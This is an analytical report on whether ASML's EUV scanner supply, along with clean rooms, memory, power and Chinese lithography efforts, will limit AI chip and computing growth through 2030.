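The last row assumes that all scanners delivered from 2028 are NXE:3800Fs rated at 260 wafers per hour, and that fabs get 55 percent of the rated speed. It leaves out upgrades and high-NA machines, which would raise the ceiling further. ASML's higher production plans add only 8 percent to Patel's ceiling, and faster machines add another 74 percent.

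Holding deliveries at 110 a year after 2028 is probably too cautious, since ASML is still looking for more capacity, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). If deliveries instead rose by 30 percent in both 2029 and 2030, an average of about 803 scanners would be in use in 2030. At Patel's speed, that would raise the ceiling only from 216 to 237 gigawatts, because the extra machines would arrive so late.

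All of these estimates also assume that chips in 2030 will need as many EUV passes per gigawatt as Rubin does. ASML expects chipmakers to use more EUV in both logic and memory. If the requirement rose from 2 million passes per gigawatt to 2.5 million, every ceiling would fall by a fifth, and the highest would drop from 375 gigawatts to 300.

### How many scanners will work for AI

Patel said phones and PCs will keep some of the scanners. If AI had half of all scanners in 2030, the ceiling would be 108 gigawatts a year at the scanner speed he assumed and about 187 with the faster models. AI's share is already higher than half on some processes. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027, partly because phone chips are moving to 2 nm. Phone chips still need EUV scanners at 2 nm, so AI's share of all scanners is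 lower than its share of 3 nm wafers.

The number of gigawatts also depends on which companies receive the machines. An analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, quoted by Lapedus (2026) in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, estimated that TSMC could get 38 of the 88 EUV scanners ASML would deliver in 2027, though TSMC wanted about 45. At Patel's speed, a gigawatt needs 2.0 scanners for logic and 1.4 for memory. If TSMC used all 38 for AI, they would add 19 gigawatts of logic chips a year. Dividing all 88 scanners by 3.4 gives 26 gigawatts, but that requires logic and memory makers to receive them in a ratio of 2.0 to 1.4.

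With 45 scanners, TSMC could support another 3.5 gigawatts a year. The memory for the original 19 gigawatts would take about 26 scanners, so the other 50 machines would be more than enough if memory makers got most of them and used them for AI. Memory makers can't lend TSMC their spare scanners, and Patel says converting a DRAM fab to logic would take a long time because the two need different machines besides the scanners.

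Patel compared his ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year with AI companies' stated goals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 a year, which is about a quarter of the ceiling. Patel thought this reasonable because he expected OpenAI to have access to a similar share of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, the generation before Rubin, in 2026. He also thought Anthropic and Google would probably each need as much, and Elon Musk wanted 100 gigawatts a year in space by 2028 or 2029. Together, these goals add up to 256 gigawatts a year. That exceeds Patel's ceiling even if no scanners are used for phone chips, but is below the 375 gigawatts that faster scanners could support. The companies have ordered far fewer chips than these goals would require, so the total is a poor forecast of demand.

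### $1.2 billion of scanners and a $50 billion data centre

Patel estimates that 3.5 scanners cost $1.2 billion and that a one-gigawatt data centre, including its chips, costs about $50 billion, so the scanners cost about 2.4 percent as much as the data centre. His figures work out to about $340 million per scanner, which is between the roughly $270 million price of a low-NA machine in 2026 and the $400 million he expects by 2028. At $270 million each, 3.4 scanners would cost about $0.9 billion.

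The cost of the data centre varies too. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* assumes grid power and Nvidia Blackwell servers, and notes that on-site generation or other servers would change the cost. Even if a one-gigawatt data centre cost only $30 billion, $1.2 billion of scanners would equal 4 percent of that.

The comparison also exaggerates the scanners' share, because they keep working after they have made the chips for one data centre. If they work for ten years at the same speed, they make chips for ten gigawatts, and each gigawatt accounts for $120 million of their purchase price, or 0.24 percent of the data centre's cost. If ASML doubled its price of $270 million, the scanner cost per gigawatt would rise by only about $90 million.

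Scanner prices affect a chipmaker's costs much more than an AI company's. Patel estimates that EUV makes up about 28 percent of the cost of a 3 nm wafer, so doubling the price of scanners could raise TSMC's cost per wafer by as much as 28 percent. This helps explain why TSMC resists increases in scanner prices. At Epoch AI's price of $20,000 a wafer, the 3 nm wafers for a gigawatt cost $1.1 billion. If TSMC raised that price by 28 percent, the data centre would cost about $0.3 billion more, or 0.6 percent.

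AI companies should therefore be willing to pay far more than the current price to get a scanner sooner. At Patel's speed, one scanner makes enough chips in a year for about 0.3 gigawatts. He puts the annual rent for a gigawatt of computing at roughly $10 billion, so those chips would bring in about $3 billion a year. He gives a gross margin of roughly 35 percent for a typical rental of older Nvidia chips. At that margin, the gross profit would be about $1 billion a year, almost four times the price of the scanner. This applies only if nothing else is in short supply, because an extra scanner is worth little to a chipmaker with no fab to put it in, or to an AI company that can't get enough memory.

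Patel suggested a way for ASML to profit from this willingness to pay. An investor could offer the company $1 billion for the right to buy ten scanners two years later, then sell that right to a chipmaker once the shortage became obvious. The right alone would cost $100 million per scanner, more than a third of the 2026 price. Patel doubted that ASML would agree, but accepted that the offer might at least show the company how much demand there was.

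## Whether scanner supply limits new leading-edge fabs

In 2026, a shortage of finished clean rooms limited new chipmaking capacity more than the supply of EUV scanners did. Scanners will probably become the tighter limit for logic chips around 2028, when more fabs open and ASML expects to make fewer machines than its customers want. Even then, AI computing power can grow several times faster than the number of scanners, because chip designs improve and chipmakers shift wafers from phones and PCs to AI.

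A supply limit is binding if relaxing it would raise output. Scanners are the binding limit for a chipmaker if one more would let it produce more wafers. If the extra scanner would sit unused until builders finish the clean room, the limit is the building instead. The binding limit can differ between companies, and scanners can be scarce and expensive without holding up a particular fab.

### Signs of a scanner shortage

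Evidence from 2026 suggests that a shortage of clean rooms, more than of scanners, limits new leading-edge fabs. The clearest sign that scanners were the limit would be finished clean rooms standing empty without them. In March, however, Patel called clean rooms the biggest bottleneck for fabs in 2026 and 2027, and said memory makers had nowhere to put more tools. Micron had bought an existing fab from a Taiwanese maker of older chips, which would make little sense if it had empty clean rooms of its own.

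ASML's July call with investors supports him. In StatementDog's transcript, analysts from Morgan Stanley and Berenberg both mention customers' lack of clean-room space, and Fouquet says customers want more capacity from their existing fabs as quickly as possible. He also says ASML raised its output enough to meet their requests for more machines in 2026.

Strong sales of upgrades are consistent with a shortage of floor space, because an upgrade adds capacity without using more of it. By October ASML had raised its forecast for 2026 growth in service and upgrade revenue from just over 30 percent to about 50 percent, according to *ASML Holding NV* (2026), an interview with Fouquet and Dassen. These sales are weaker evidence than Micron's purchase, since a chipmaker that had plenty of space but couldn't get more scanners would buy upgrades too.

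Rationed deliveries would be another sign that scanner supply limits new fabs. ASML's order book for 2027 is nearly full, which shows that demand has reached capacity but not by how much it exceeds it. TD Cowen estimates that TSMC would get 38 scanners in 2027 but wanted about 45. If every customer wanted more in the same proportion, total demand would be roughly 104 scanners against a supply of 88. The TD Cowen estimate is one analyst's guess about one buyer, and TSMC may not have room for all 45.

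A rising price is harder to interpret, because ASML normally charges more for faster machines. At $270 million, an NXE:3800E that exposes 230 wafers per hour costs about $1.17 million per wafer per hour. At the same rate, an NXE:3800F that exposes 260 wafers per hour would cost $305 million. At the $400 million that Patel expects by 2028, it would cost $1.54 million per wafer per hour, or 31 percent more than the NXE:3800E.

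Dassen told analysts in July that customers had in effect paid for extra speed and got sharper images and better alignment free. ASML was discussing how to charge for more of that value. By October it had finished those talks with its main customers, and Dassen expected some effect on results in 2027 and the full effect from 2028. The price increase shows that ASML's bargaining position has improved, but not that scanners were already delaying fabs in 2026.

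Long lead times may also reflect early ordering rather than a shortage. In October ASML was taking many orders for 2028, and some customers wanted to order for 2029 or 2030. A chipmaker that starts building a fab in late 2026 won't need most of its scanners until 2028 or 2029. A customer that asked for delivery in 2028 and had to accept 2029 would be better evidence of a shortage, but ASML has not disclosed any such case.

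Fabs also need immersion DUV scanners, whose supply was in some ways the more immediate problem in 2026. A 3 nm wafer has about 50 patterned layers that don't use EUV, so a fab without enough DUV machines can't finish its wafers either. Dassen said ASML had asked Zeiss in 2025 to prepare for far fewer immersion machines than customers turned out to want. Deliveries were therefore low in the first half of 2026, and ASML planned to make up the shortfall in the second half.

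### From balance to shortfall in three months

ASML's view of its capacity changed between July and October. In July an analyst asked whether 85 low-NA scanners in 2027 and 110 in 2028 would satisfy demand. Fouquet replied that "the capacity is there to meet the demand", but added that customers were still revising their forecasts. In the October interview he said that two increases of 30 percent would not be enough and that ASML had to do more.

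Euronews' *ASML posts record €11.7 billion in sales* (2026) describes ASML's warning that supply would not fully meet demand as covering both 2027 and 2028. The search for extra capacity was mainly about 2028, according to 第一财经's *阿斯麦：目前的2027年和2028年供应量将无法完全满足需求* (2026). ASML did not say how many scanners short it expected to be.

The next table shows how quickly ASML's outlook had changed before that. The figures for the first two dates come from ASML (2024) and ASML (2025), and the July sales forecast comes from ASML's second-quarter results. The scanner numbers are the value of EUV orders divided by that year's average EUV revenue per machine.

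| Date | EUV orders in the quarter | ASML's outlook |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | €1.4 billion, about 7 scanners | Sales of €30 billion to €35 billion in 2025 |
| October 2025 | €3.6 billion, about 15 scanners | 2026 sales no lower than in 2025 |
| July 2026 | not published | 2026 sales of €43 billion to €45 billion, and enough capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 |
| October 2026 | not published | 2026 sales of €44 billion to €45 billion, and too little capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 |

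In October 2025 ASML said only that its sales would not fall in 2026. A year later it expected them to rise by 36 percent. Its forecasts for 2028 could be wrong by as much, in either direction.

The October warning may be slightly exaggerated. A seller benefits when customers worry about running short, since they order earlier and accept higher prices. Several chipmakers may also be planning for the same AI orders. But ASML had already finished its price talks and was looking for more capacity, which would cost it money if the demand were not real.

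Fouquet also said that chipmakers expected their own supply to fall short of demand until at least 2028. This confirms a shortage of chips but doesn't show whether chipmakers lack scanners, clean rooms, memory or the confidence to build.

### Clean rooms first, scanners later

Patel expects scanners to become the main limit on AI chip production by 2028 or 2029. He argues that when demand jumps, almost everything runs short, but companies fix the quick problems first, so the part of the supply chain that takes longest to expand eventually limits production.

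| What must expand | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Data centre | less than a year, and as little as eight months |
| Fab | two to three years |
| Zeiss's Oberkochen site | over four years from breaking ground to the first occupied building |

Memory is an example of how the delay builds up. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. AI models that work through long documents and long chains of reasoning then needed much more memory, but prices took about a year to reflect it. The companies took another three to six months to start building, and construction takes about two years. Patel therefore expects few important new memory fabs before late 2027 or 2028. Their clean rooms will be ready at around the same time, and each will need scanners.

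With its planned output of 110 scanners in 2028, ASML could equip three logic fabs and nine DRAM fabs that each process 100,000 wafers a month. Each logic fab would need about 21 NXE:3800Es, as calculated earlier, and each DRAM fab only about five. At Patel's slower speed, ASML could equip about half as many fabs.

A shortage of scanners is therefore more likely to delay logic than memory. Building nine memory fabs on that scale would be an enormous project. But memory makers will use part of their allocation in existing fabs, because each new generation of DRAM has more EUV layers.

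ASML's planned output is too small for very large logic fabs. According to Patel, Elon Musk wants a fab that processes a million wafers a month. At 20 EUV passes per wafer, it would need more than 200 scanners, while ASML plans to make 195 low-NA machines for all its customers in 2027 and 2028 combined. Euronext reports that Dassen told reporters ASML's expansion already allows for Musk's planned Terafab in Texas. ASML must therefore expect the fab to start at a small fraction of a million wafers a month.

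Chipmakers' caution could also keep scanners from becoming the limit. TSMC spent about $100 billion on factories and equipment over three years, which is small compared with the demand AI companies describe. Patel says TSMC prefers to give capacity to steadier products, such as ordinary server processors, before fast-growing AI chips. When Google asked for more wafers for 2026, he says, TSMC could offer perhaps 5 to 10 percent more. If TSMC built fewer fabs than AI companies want, those companies would lack chips even if ASML filled every TSMC order on time.

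This caution was fading by autumn 2026. ASML said in July that memory makers were planning several very large fabs, to open in stages, and Fouquet said in October that customers were speeding up their plans and announcing new fabs. The more fabs chipmakers build, the more likely it is that the scanner shortage will begin when Patel predicts.

### Memory, packaging and power

Scanners were not an obvious main limit a few years earlier. In August 2024, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a report by the research institute Epoch AI, identified electric power and chip manufacturing as the tightest constraints on the size of AI training runs. Within chip manufacturing, Epoch AI was most concerned about high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, because AI processors used only a small part of TSMC's leading-edge wafers at the time.

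Later evidence has supported the concern about memory but not the assumption that leading-edge wafers were plentiful, since AI chips already account for more than half of TSMC's 3 nm output.

Memory prices were the strongest sign of scarcity in 2026. Patel estimated in March that ordinary DRAM had risen from $3 or $4 per gigabyte to about $12, and he expected the price to double again. He also estimated that memory accounted for about 30 percent of the big technology companies' capital spending for the year. Scanner prices had risen much less. This comparison exaggerates the difference in scarcity, because DRAM prices respond quickly to a shortage while ASML agrees its prices long in advance. Still, the price gap and the lack of clean rooms make memory a more likely limit than scanners until the new fabs open.

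Advanced packaging joins processors and stacks of memory into one unit. A shortage of TSMC's version, CoWoS, limited AI chip production a few years ago. Patel considers packaging much simpler than making the chips, and companies can add packaging lines faster than fabs. Packaging could run short again for a few quarters, but probably not for long enough to leave scanners idle.

Power is a more serious candidate for the main limit. Patel put the AI capacity going into service in 2026 at 20 to 30 gigawatts, counting only the electricity that servers use. Cooling and losses add another 20 to 30 percent. He doesn't expect power to be the main limit, because data centres can use ship engines, fuel cells, aircraft-derived turbines and solar panels with batteries when the grid or ordinary gas turbines are not available. These sources cost more, but electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing.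 If the price of power doubled, the hourly cost of running an Nvidia H100 processor would rise from $1.40 to about $1.50.

That argument is convincing for the next couple of years but less so for 2030, when Patel considers 200 gigawatts of chips a year possible. Those chips would need 240 to 260 gigawatts of new power every year. He suggests that batteries and backup plants could free about 20 percent of the US grid, or about 200 gigawatts, by covering the few hours of peak demand. But data centres could take up that capacity only once. It is also unclear how much of the "hundreds of gigawatts" he expects from on-site generation would arrive in any one year.

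Construction workers could also run short. Patel's interviewer estimates that about 5,000 people worked on a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas. At that rate, building 200 gigawatts in a year would take more than 800,000 workers. Patel agrees that labour is a large constraint, but expects factories in Asia to deliver ready-made sections with the servers, cooling and wiring already installed. If a shortage of power or labour stopped AI companies from using more chips, they would eventually order fewer, and the scanner shortage would ease.

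### How earlier shortages ended

In 2022, ASML had more orders than it could fill. That shortage ended when chipmakers cut back, before ASML reached the capacity it had planned. By the third quarter of 2024, its EUV orders were worth only about seven machines. Sceptics can reasonably expect the same to happen again.

A fairly small change in chipmakers' plans would end the shortage, since most new scanners go into expansion. Suppose customers want 130 scanners in 2028, about as far above the supply of 110 as the number TSMC reportedly wanted was above its expected share. The shortage would end if customers slowed the growth of their scanner stock from 28 to 23 percent.

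However, the signs of real use were stronger in 2026 than in 2022. Old AI chips should be the first to lose value in a glut, but Patel reported new two- to three-year contracts for Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, at up to $2.40 an hour. Faster successors might have been expected to push its rental price down to about $1 an hour by 2026. Buyers evidently wanted computing power immediately and would accept older chips to get it.

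Much of that demand comes from a few AI companies that are spending investors' money as well as their own revenue. If their revenue stopped growing, rental prices for old chips would probably fall first, followed by orders for new chips and then orders for scanners. Rental and memory prices would give an earlier warning than ASML's order book, which could stay full for months after demand began to fall.

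### Why AI computing grows faster than the scanner stock

A limited supply of scanners doesn't hold AI computing to the same growth rate. The computing power of the AI chips made in a year depends on four factors:

AI computing made per year = scanners × wafers exposed per scanner × AI's share of the wafers × computing power per wafer

Here a wafer counts once for each EUV pass it needs, and the number of passes per wafer stays the same. The factors multiply, so moderate growth in each produces fast growth overall.

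The example below compares 2026 with 2027. The scanner numbers are averages over each year and include only low-NA machines. Dassen said in October that ASML would ship only small quantities of the NXE:3800F in 2027, so all 85 scanners that year count as NXE:3800Es.

AI's share of EUV passes has to be estimated. At 2 million passes per gigawatt, 25 gigawatts of AI chips need 50 million passes. That is a third of the total if the world's scanners make 150 million passes in 2026, or about 49 an hour each. The example assumes that AI's share rises to 45 percent in 2027, which is slower growth than Chiam and colleagues expect for AI's share of TSMC's 3 nm wafers.

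Computing power per wafer can be estimated from Nvidia's designs. Patel gives 312 trillion operations a second for the A100 of 2020 and about 5,000 trillion for Rubin, both using 16-bit numbers. That is a 16-fold increase, but Rubin has two large dies and the A100 has one, so computing power per die has grown about eightfold in six years, or 41 percent a year.

| Factor | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
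| Low-NA scanners in place | 340 | 415 | 22% |
| Average rated speed (wafers per hour) | 167 | 177 | 6% |
| AI's share of EUV passes | 33% | 45% | 36% |
| Computing power per wafer (2026 = 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 41% |
| AI computing made per year (2026 = 1) | 1 | 2.5 | 150% |

The number of scanners grows by 22 percent, while the computing power of the year's AI chips grows to two and a half times its previous level. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add instead of multiply, new scanners account for about 22 percent of the growth, faster scanners for 7 percent, AI's larger share for 34 percent and better chips for 38 percent.

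The figure for chips is probably too low. Patel notes that AI models run across many processors, so faster memory and links between chips add to the gain. In one comparison, he finds a difference of about 20 times between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, although both use much the same manufacturing process. He chose a demanding case, in which a model has to answer quickly, and most tasks would show a smaller difference.

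Gigawatts can be a misleading measure of this growth. Patel says designers could double an AI chip's power use per square millimetre, now roughly one watt, but might get only 20 percent more performance.

### Phones and PCs can give up their wafers only once

The number of wafers used for AI can grow through a rising share of output only until that share reaches 100 percent. Chiam and colleagues expect AI's share of wafers on TSMC's 3 nm process to rise from 60 to 86 percent in 2027, which would increase AI's wafers by 43 percent even if total output stayed the same. Taking all the remaining wafers would add only another 16 percent.

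The next table extends the example to 2030. It assumes 110 low-NA scanners a year from 2028, all NXE:3800Fs, and that AI's share of EUV passes rises to 75 percent and then stays there. Capacity reflects both the number of scanners and their speed.

| Year | Growth of EUV capacity | AI's share of passes | Growth from the larger share | Growth of computing per wafer | AI computing compared with the year before |
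|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 45% | 36% | 41% | 2.5 times |
| 2028 | 33% | 60% | 33% | 41% | 2.5 times |
| 2029 | 29% | 75% | 25% | 41% | 2.3 times |
| 2030 | 23% | 75% | 0% | 41% | 1.7 times |

Yearly production of AI computing grows about 25-fold between 2026 and 2030, while the average number of scanners a little more than doubles. Growth in AI computing production slows sharply in 2030, mainly because wafers stop shifting from other products to AI.

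In this example, production would still grow about tenfold by 2030 if ASML delivered no new scanners after 2026. Its deliveries from 2027 to 2030 multiply production in 2030 by about 2.4.

A one-year shortfall in scanner deliveries matters much less than a persistent one. If ASML delivered 130 scanners in 2028 instead of 110, EUV capacity would be less than 3 percent higher that year and about 4 percent higher in 2029. In a persistent shortage, the missing machines would add up, and diverting wafers from phones to AI could no longer make up for them.

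Patel said in March that this shift had already ended. He argued that Nvidia had become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, so little capacity was left to move from phones and PCs. But his own forecasts suggest that some remained. He expected Apple to have most of TSMC's 2 nm wafers in 2026 and about half in 2027, and its share to fall quickly after that. He also thought that high memory prices could reduce smartphone sales from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 million to 600 million in 2027.

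Making fewer phones would free less memory for AI than expected from those numbers, because most of the lost sales would be cheap phones, which have less DRAM. If each had six gigabytes, making 300 million fewer phones would free 1.8 billion gigabytes. A gigawatt of Rubin systems takes as much DRAM wafer area as about 676 million gigabytes of ordinary memory, so this would support about 2.7 gigawatts a year. Even if the world stopped making the other 800 million phones, at eight gigabytes each, the freed DRAM would support only another 9.5 gigawatts a year.

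Memory production lines that switch from phones to AI can keep supplying AI every year, but they increase the supply only in the year they switch. After that, AI companies can get more memory only from denser chips, higher yields or new fabs, and the new fabs will need scanners.

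## Ways around a shortage of scanners

Besides buying faster scanners and diverting wafers from phone and PC chips, chipmakers can print fine layers without EUV, use fewer or shorter EUV passes per chip, or wait for a rival machine. Reducing the number or length of passes could help most by 2030, because it gets more out of the hundreds of scanners already in fabs. Older 7 nm fabs could add a little capacity. No rival to ASML's scanners is likely to expose many wafers before the 2030s.

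### Printing fine layers without EUV

In principle, DUV multi-patterning can go well beyond the 7 nm generation. A single immersion exposure can print lines about 71 nanometres apart, so splitting a layer four ways gives lines 18 nanometres apart, closer than the most tightly spaced wires on a 3 nm chip. But every extra step can spoil chips, and a 7 nm chip made with DUV alone takes up to 34 patterning steps, 25 more than with EUV. If each of those 25 extra steps ruined 0.5 percent of the chips, 88 percent would survive, compared with 78 percent if each ruined 1 percent.

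SMIC has gone further with DUV than any other chipmaker needs to. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) reports that SMIC uses DUV to make Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, on a process called N+3. TechInsights expects yields to be too low for data-centre AI chips, which are much larger. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, 55 percent of phone chips with an area of 1.2 square centimetres would have no defects, compared with only 2 percent of AI dies with an area of 8 square centimetres. Spare circuits would make some of the defective AI dies usable, but probably not enough to make them cheap.

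Replacing EUV also takes many immersion scanners. The 3 nm fab in the earlier example starts 100,000 wafers a month and needs 24 million EUV passes a year. If three or four immersion exposures replaced each pass, the fab would need 72 million to 96 million exposures a year. An immersion scanner with a top speed of about 300 wafers per hour, working at 55 percent of that, completes 1.45 million a year, so the fab would need 50 to 66 of them in place of 21 NXE:3800Es.

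Those machines would cost $4.5 billion to $6 billion at the price of nearly $90 million each given in TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The EUV scanners would cost a similar amount, about $5.7 billion. But the DUV fab would also need many more etching and coating machines, and clean-room space for them, which chipmakers were already short of in 2026.

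ASML can't supply many such fabs either. It plans to make 39 more immersion scanners in 2027 than in 2026, but a single such fab would need more than that, and ordinary fabs need immersion scanners too.

### The argument over older fabs

The 7 nm fabs already have their DUV machines. In the March 2026 interview, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Dylan Patel why AI companies couldn't use those fabs if EUV scanners ran short. Nvidia's B100 performs only about three times as many 16-bit operations a second as the much older A100, a 7 nm chip, and part of the gain came from better design, which Nvidia could repeat on 7 nm. The host guessed that using the older process might halve the performance per wafer. He put capacity at perhaps 150,000 wafers a month for 3 nm and about the same for 7 nm, and suggested that the old fabs might add 50 or 100 gigawatts.

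Dylan Patel replied that 16-bit arithmetic is the wrong test. Nvidia designed the A100 for it, but later chips mainly for 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers, which need less circuitry per operation. He added that the links between chips slow down a model that runs on many of them. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in a rack, and about 0.1 terabytes a second between racks. The Chinese company DeepSeek spread one model over 160 processors. If each chip did a third as much work, the same job would need 480 chips, and more of the data would cross the slow links.

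His main example, the 20-fold gap between Hopper and Blackwell, is weaker than it sounds because the two chips are made with much the same process. Better links and system design must therefore explain most of the gap, and a new 7 nm chip could use some of those improvements. He agreed that some would carry over, but said that some of Rubin's improvements would be impossible on 7 nm.

The two also discussed putting more dies in one package, so that less data has to leave it. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two dies. Patel pointed out that larger packages are harder to cool and to supply with data, and that 3 nm chips can use the same packaging. The last point matters less in a shortage, because if TSMC has sold all its 3 nm wafers, a buyer has to choose between a 7 nm chip and no chip. Patel conceded that computing could become valuable enough for this to happen, and the high rents for old H100s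 suggest that buyers would accept slower chips.

The host's figure of 50 to 100 gigawatts is still much too high. At 150,000 a month, the fabs produce 1.8 million wafers a year. Rubin needs about 55,000 logic wafers per gigawatt, so even if 7 nm chips needed no more, the total would be 33 gigawatts. Those gigawatts would also do far less computing than Rubin's:

| 7 nm design | Computing per wafer compared with Rubin | Worth of 1.8 million wafers a year, in gigawatts of Rubin | EUV scanners needed to make the same logic on 3 nm |
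|---|---|---|---|
| The A100 as built | one eighth | 4 | 8 |
| A new chip | one third | 11 | 20 |

The first row compares 16-bit speeds per die. The second assumes that computing falls only in proportion to circuit density. TSMC advertised density gains of about 1.8 times from 7 to 5 nm and 1.6 times from 5 to 3 nm, or nearly three times overall. The scanner numbers use Patel's figure of 75 wafers per hour, and newer machines would halve those numbers. So even taking all the world's 7 nm lines from every other customer would replace at most about two months of the output ASML is considering for 2028.

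The old design would also use about three times as much electricity as Rubin for the same computing power. An A100 draws about 400 watts, or 1.3 watts per trillion operations a second, compared with about 0.4 for Rubin. Matching four gigawatts of Rubin would take roughly 13 gigawatts of A100s, so data centres would need another nine gigawatts. A100s also need memory, so older fabs help only when logic chips are scarcer than memory.

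### Fewer or shorter EUV passes

A chipmaker can redesign a process to use fewer EUV layers, as TSMC did with the later version of its 3 nm process. Spacing features more widely lets DUV print some layers, but it can make the chip bigger. If TSMC cut the passes on a wafer from 20 to 17 and each chip grew by 5 percent, the passes per chip would fall by 11 percent (0.85 × 1.05 = 0.89). With memory unchanged, a gigawatt would need 3.2 scanners at Patel's speed instead of 3.4.

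Pattern-shaping tools can eliminate the second exposure on some layers that would otherwise need two. When two slots must end very close together, a fab may have to print them with separate masks. With a shaping tool, the fab can print both slots in one exposure, then use a slanted beam to lengthen them in one direction and narrow the gap between their ends. Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, introduced such a machine in 2023. Suppose a future process has 20 EUV layers and needs 25 exposures because five of the layers take two each. Shaping three of those five would reduce the total to 22, a saving of 12 percent.

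Better resists shorten each pass. A resist that absorbs more light, such as one containing metal, can form a clean pattern at a lower dose. An NXE:3800E that exposes 172 wafers per hour at 50 millijoules, as estimated earlier, would expose 197 at 40, or 14 percent more. The same gain across the 732 low-NA scanners expected to be at work in 2030 would equal about 100 extra machines, nearly a year of deliveries. This estimate is generous, since many layers already use lower doses and finer patterns will push doses up. Chipmakers may also prefer to use a better resist to reduce defects rather than to lower the dose.

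Memory makers could save the most EUV passes. They are moving from multi-patterning to EUV because it costs less, according to Benzinga's transcript of the July call, but in a shortage they could postpone the switch. Cutting the average from 4.8 EUV passes per memory wafer to one would save about 650,000 passes per gigawatt, or the work of 0.6 of an NXE:3800E in a busy fab. If each pass were replaced by two or three immersion exposures, that work would need 0.9 to 1.3 immersion scanners. At 100 gigawatts a year, memory makers would free 56 EUV scanners and need 90 to 130 more immersion scanners. ASML could perhaps build that many over several years, but not in time for a sudden shortage.

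### China's EUV prototype

China has a machine that makes EUV light but, as far as is publicly known, has not yet produced chips. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype in Shenzhen that fills nearly a whole factory floor. A team of former ASML engineers completed it in early 2025, using parts from old ASML machines and, according to two of Reuters' sources, restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography parts while cameras record their work. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. The team has struggled most with the optics, since it can't buy mirrors from Zeiss.

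News since then has mostly been about components and intentions. In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described an EUV prototype that had produced no chips. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October that China was developing EUV machines, but *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (WinFuture, 2026) reports no timetable.

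The same month, a Shanghai start-up called Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt light source, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). The company says Chinese suppliers make 90 percent of the source's components and promises a commercial product in three to five years. ASML took about seven years to get from 10 watts to 250 in volume production. At that pace, Langdao Silex would reach 250 watts in about 2032 or 2033, and would still have only the light source, which is one part of a scanner.

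South Korean specialists interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV scanner within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thinks China's announcements of progress may partly aim to persuade the United States that its export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University says state-funded projects have to show results to attract more money. Both motives are good reasons to withhold judgment until the prototypes produce chips, though neither means that the prototypes are fake.

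The table shows roughly when China would make 5 nm chips in volume with its own EUV scanners if it progressed as fast as ASML did. TSMC first made 5 nm chips in volume with ASML's machines in 2020.

| ASML machine that China's 2025 prototype matches | Year ASML had it | Years to volume 5 nm production | Same pace from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First working prototype | 2001 | 19 | 2044 |
| Early demonstration tools | 2006–2008 | 12–14 | 2037–2039 |
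| NXE:3100, the first pre-production scanner | 2010 | 10 | 2035 |

The middle row comes from AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. The forecast rates the Chinese machine as less advanced than the NXE:3100 because so many of its parts are foreign. A second method in the forecast takes the 23 years from the start of the American-led EUV programme in 1997 to 2020 and adds them to a Chinese start in 2015 or 2021, which gives 2038 or 2044. According to TrendForce, analysts at the bank UBS compare China's current position with ASML's in about 2004 and also think a Chinese EUV scanner is unlikely within ten years.

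All these estimates depend on ASML's experience alone, and China has some advantages that ASML didn't have. It knows that tin droplets work, whereas ASML first spent time on xenon. It can hire people who have already built the machines, and it can keep going without making a profit. AI Futures Project also expects AI to speed up some of the research, though engineers would still have to run slow physical experiments. But China's suppliers lack the decades of experience that Zeiss and TRUMPF had, and its chipmakers prefer ASML's machines wherever they can get them.

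Patel is more optimistic and expects China to have working EUV scanners by 2030, but not to be making many. He says ASML took five to seven years to go from a working laboratory machine to mass production. At that pace, counting from 2025, China would reach mass production between 2030 and 2032. Even then, output would be small at first, since ASML delivered only about 20 scanners in its first seven years of shipments. China will therefore probably add almost nothing to the world's EUV capacity by 2030.

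### Chinese immersion machines

China could add DUV capacity sooner. A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, has begun producing immersion scanners, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). It reportedly plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with ASML's 130 and 169. The machines still need testing and remain far behind ASML's. JP Morgan analysts cautioned that a few working tools don't prove that a fab can process thousands of wafers on them with good alignment, speed and yield.

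These machines may not be wholly Chinese either. Stanciuc (2026), citing a Financial Times report, writes in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* that China's flagship immersion scanner uses Zeiss projection lenses. Zeiss says it supplies only ASML, so the lenses may have come from second-hand equipment. That supply would run out long before China could build hundreds of scanners.

Forecasts for Chinese DUV machines differ partly because they are about different milestones. UBS expects volume production of immersion machines within two to five years. AI Futures Project's forecasts for when such machines will make 7 nm chips on a large commercial scale range from 2032 to 2038. Both could be right, because ASML shipped its first immersion scanner in 2004 and TSMC didn't begin volume production at 7 nm until 2018.

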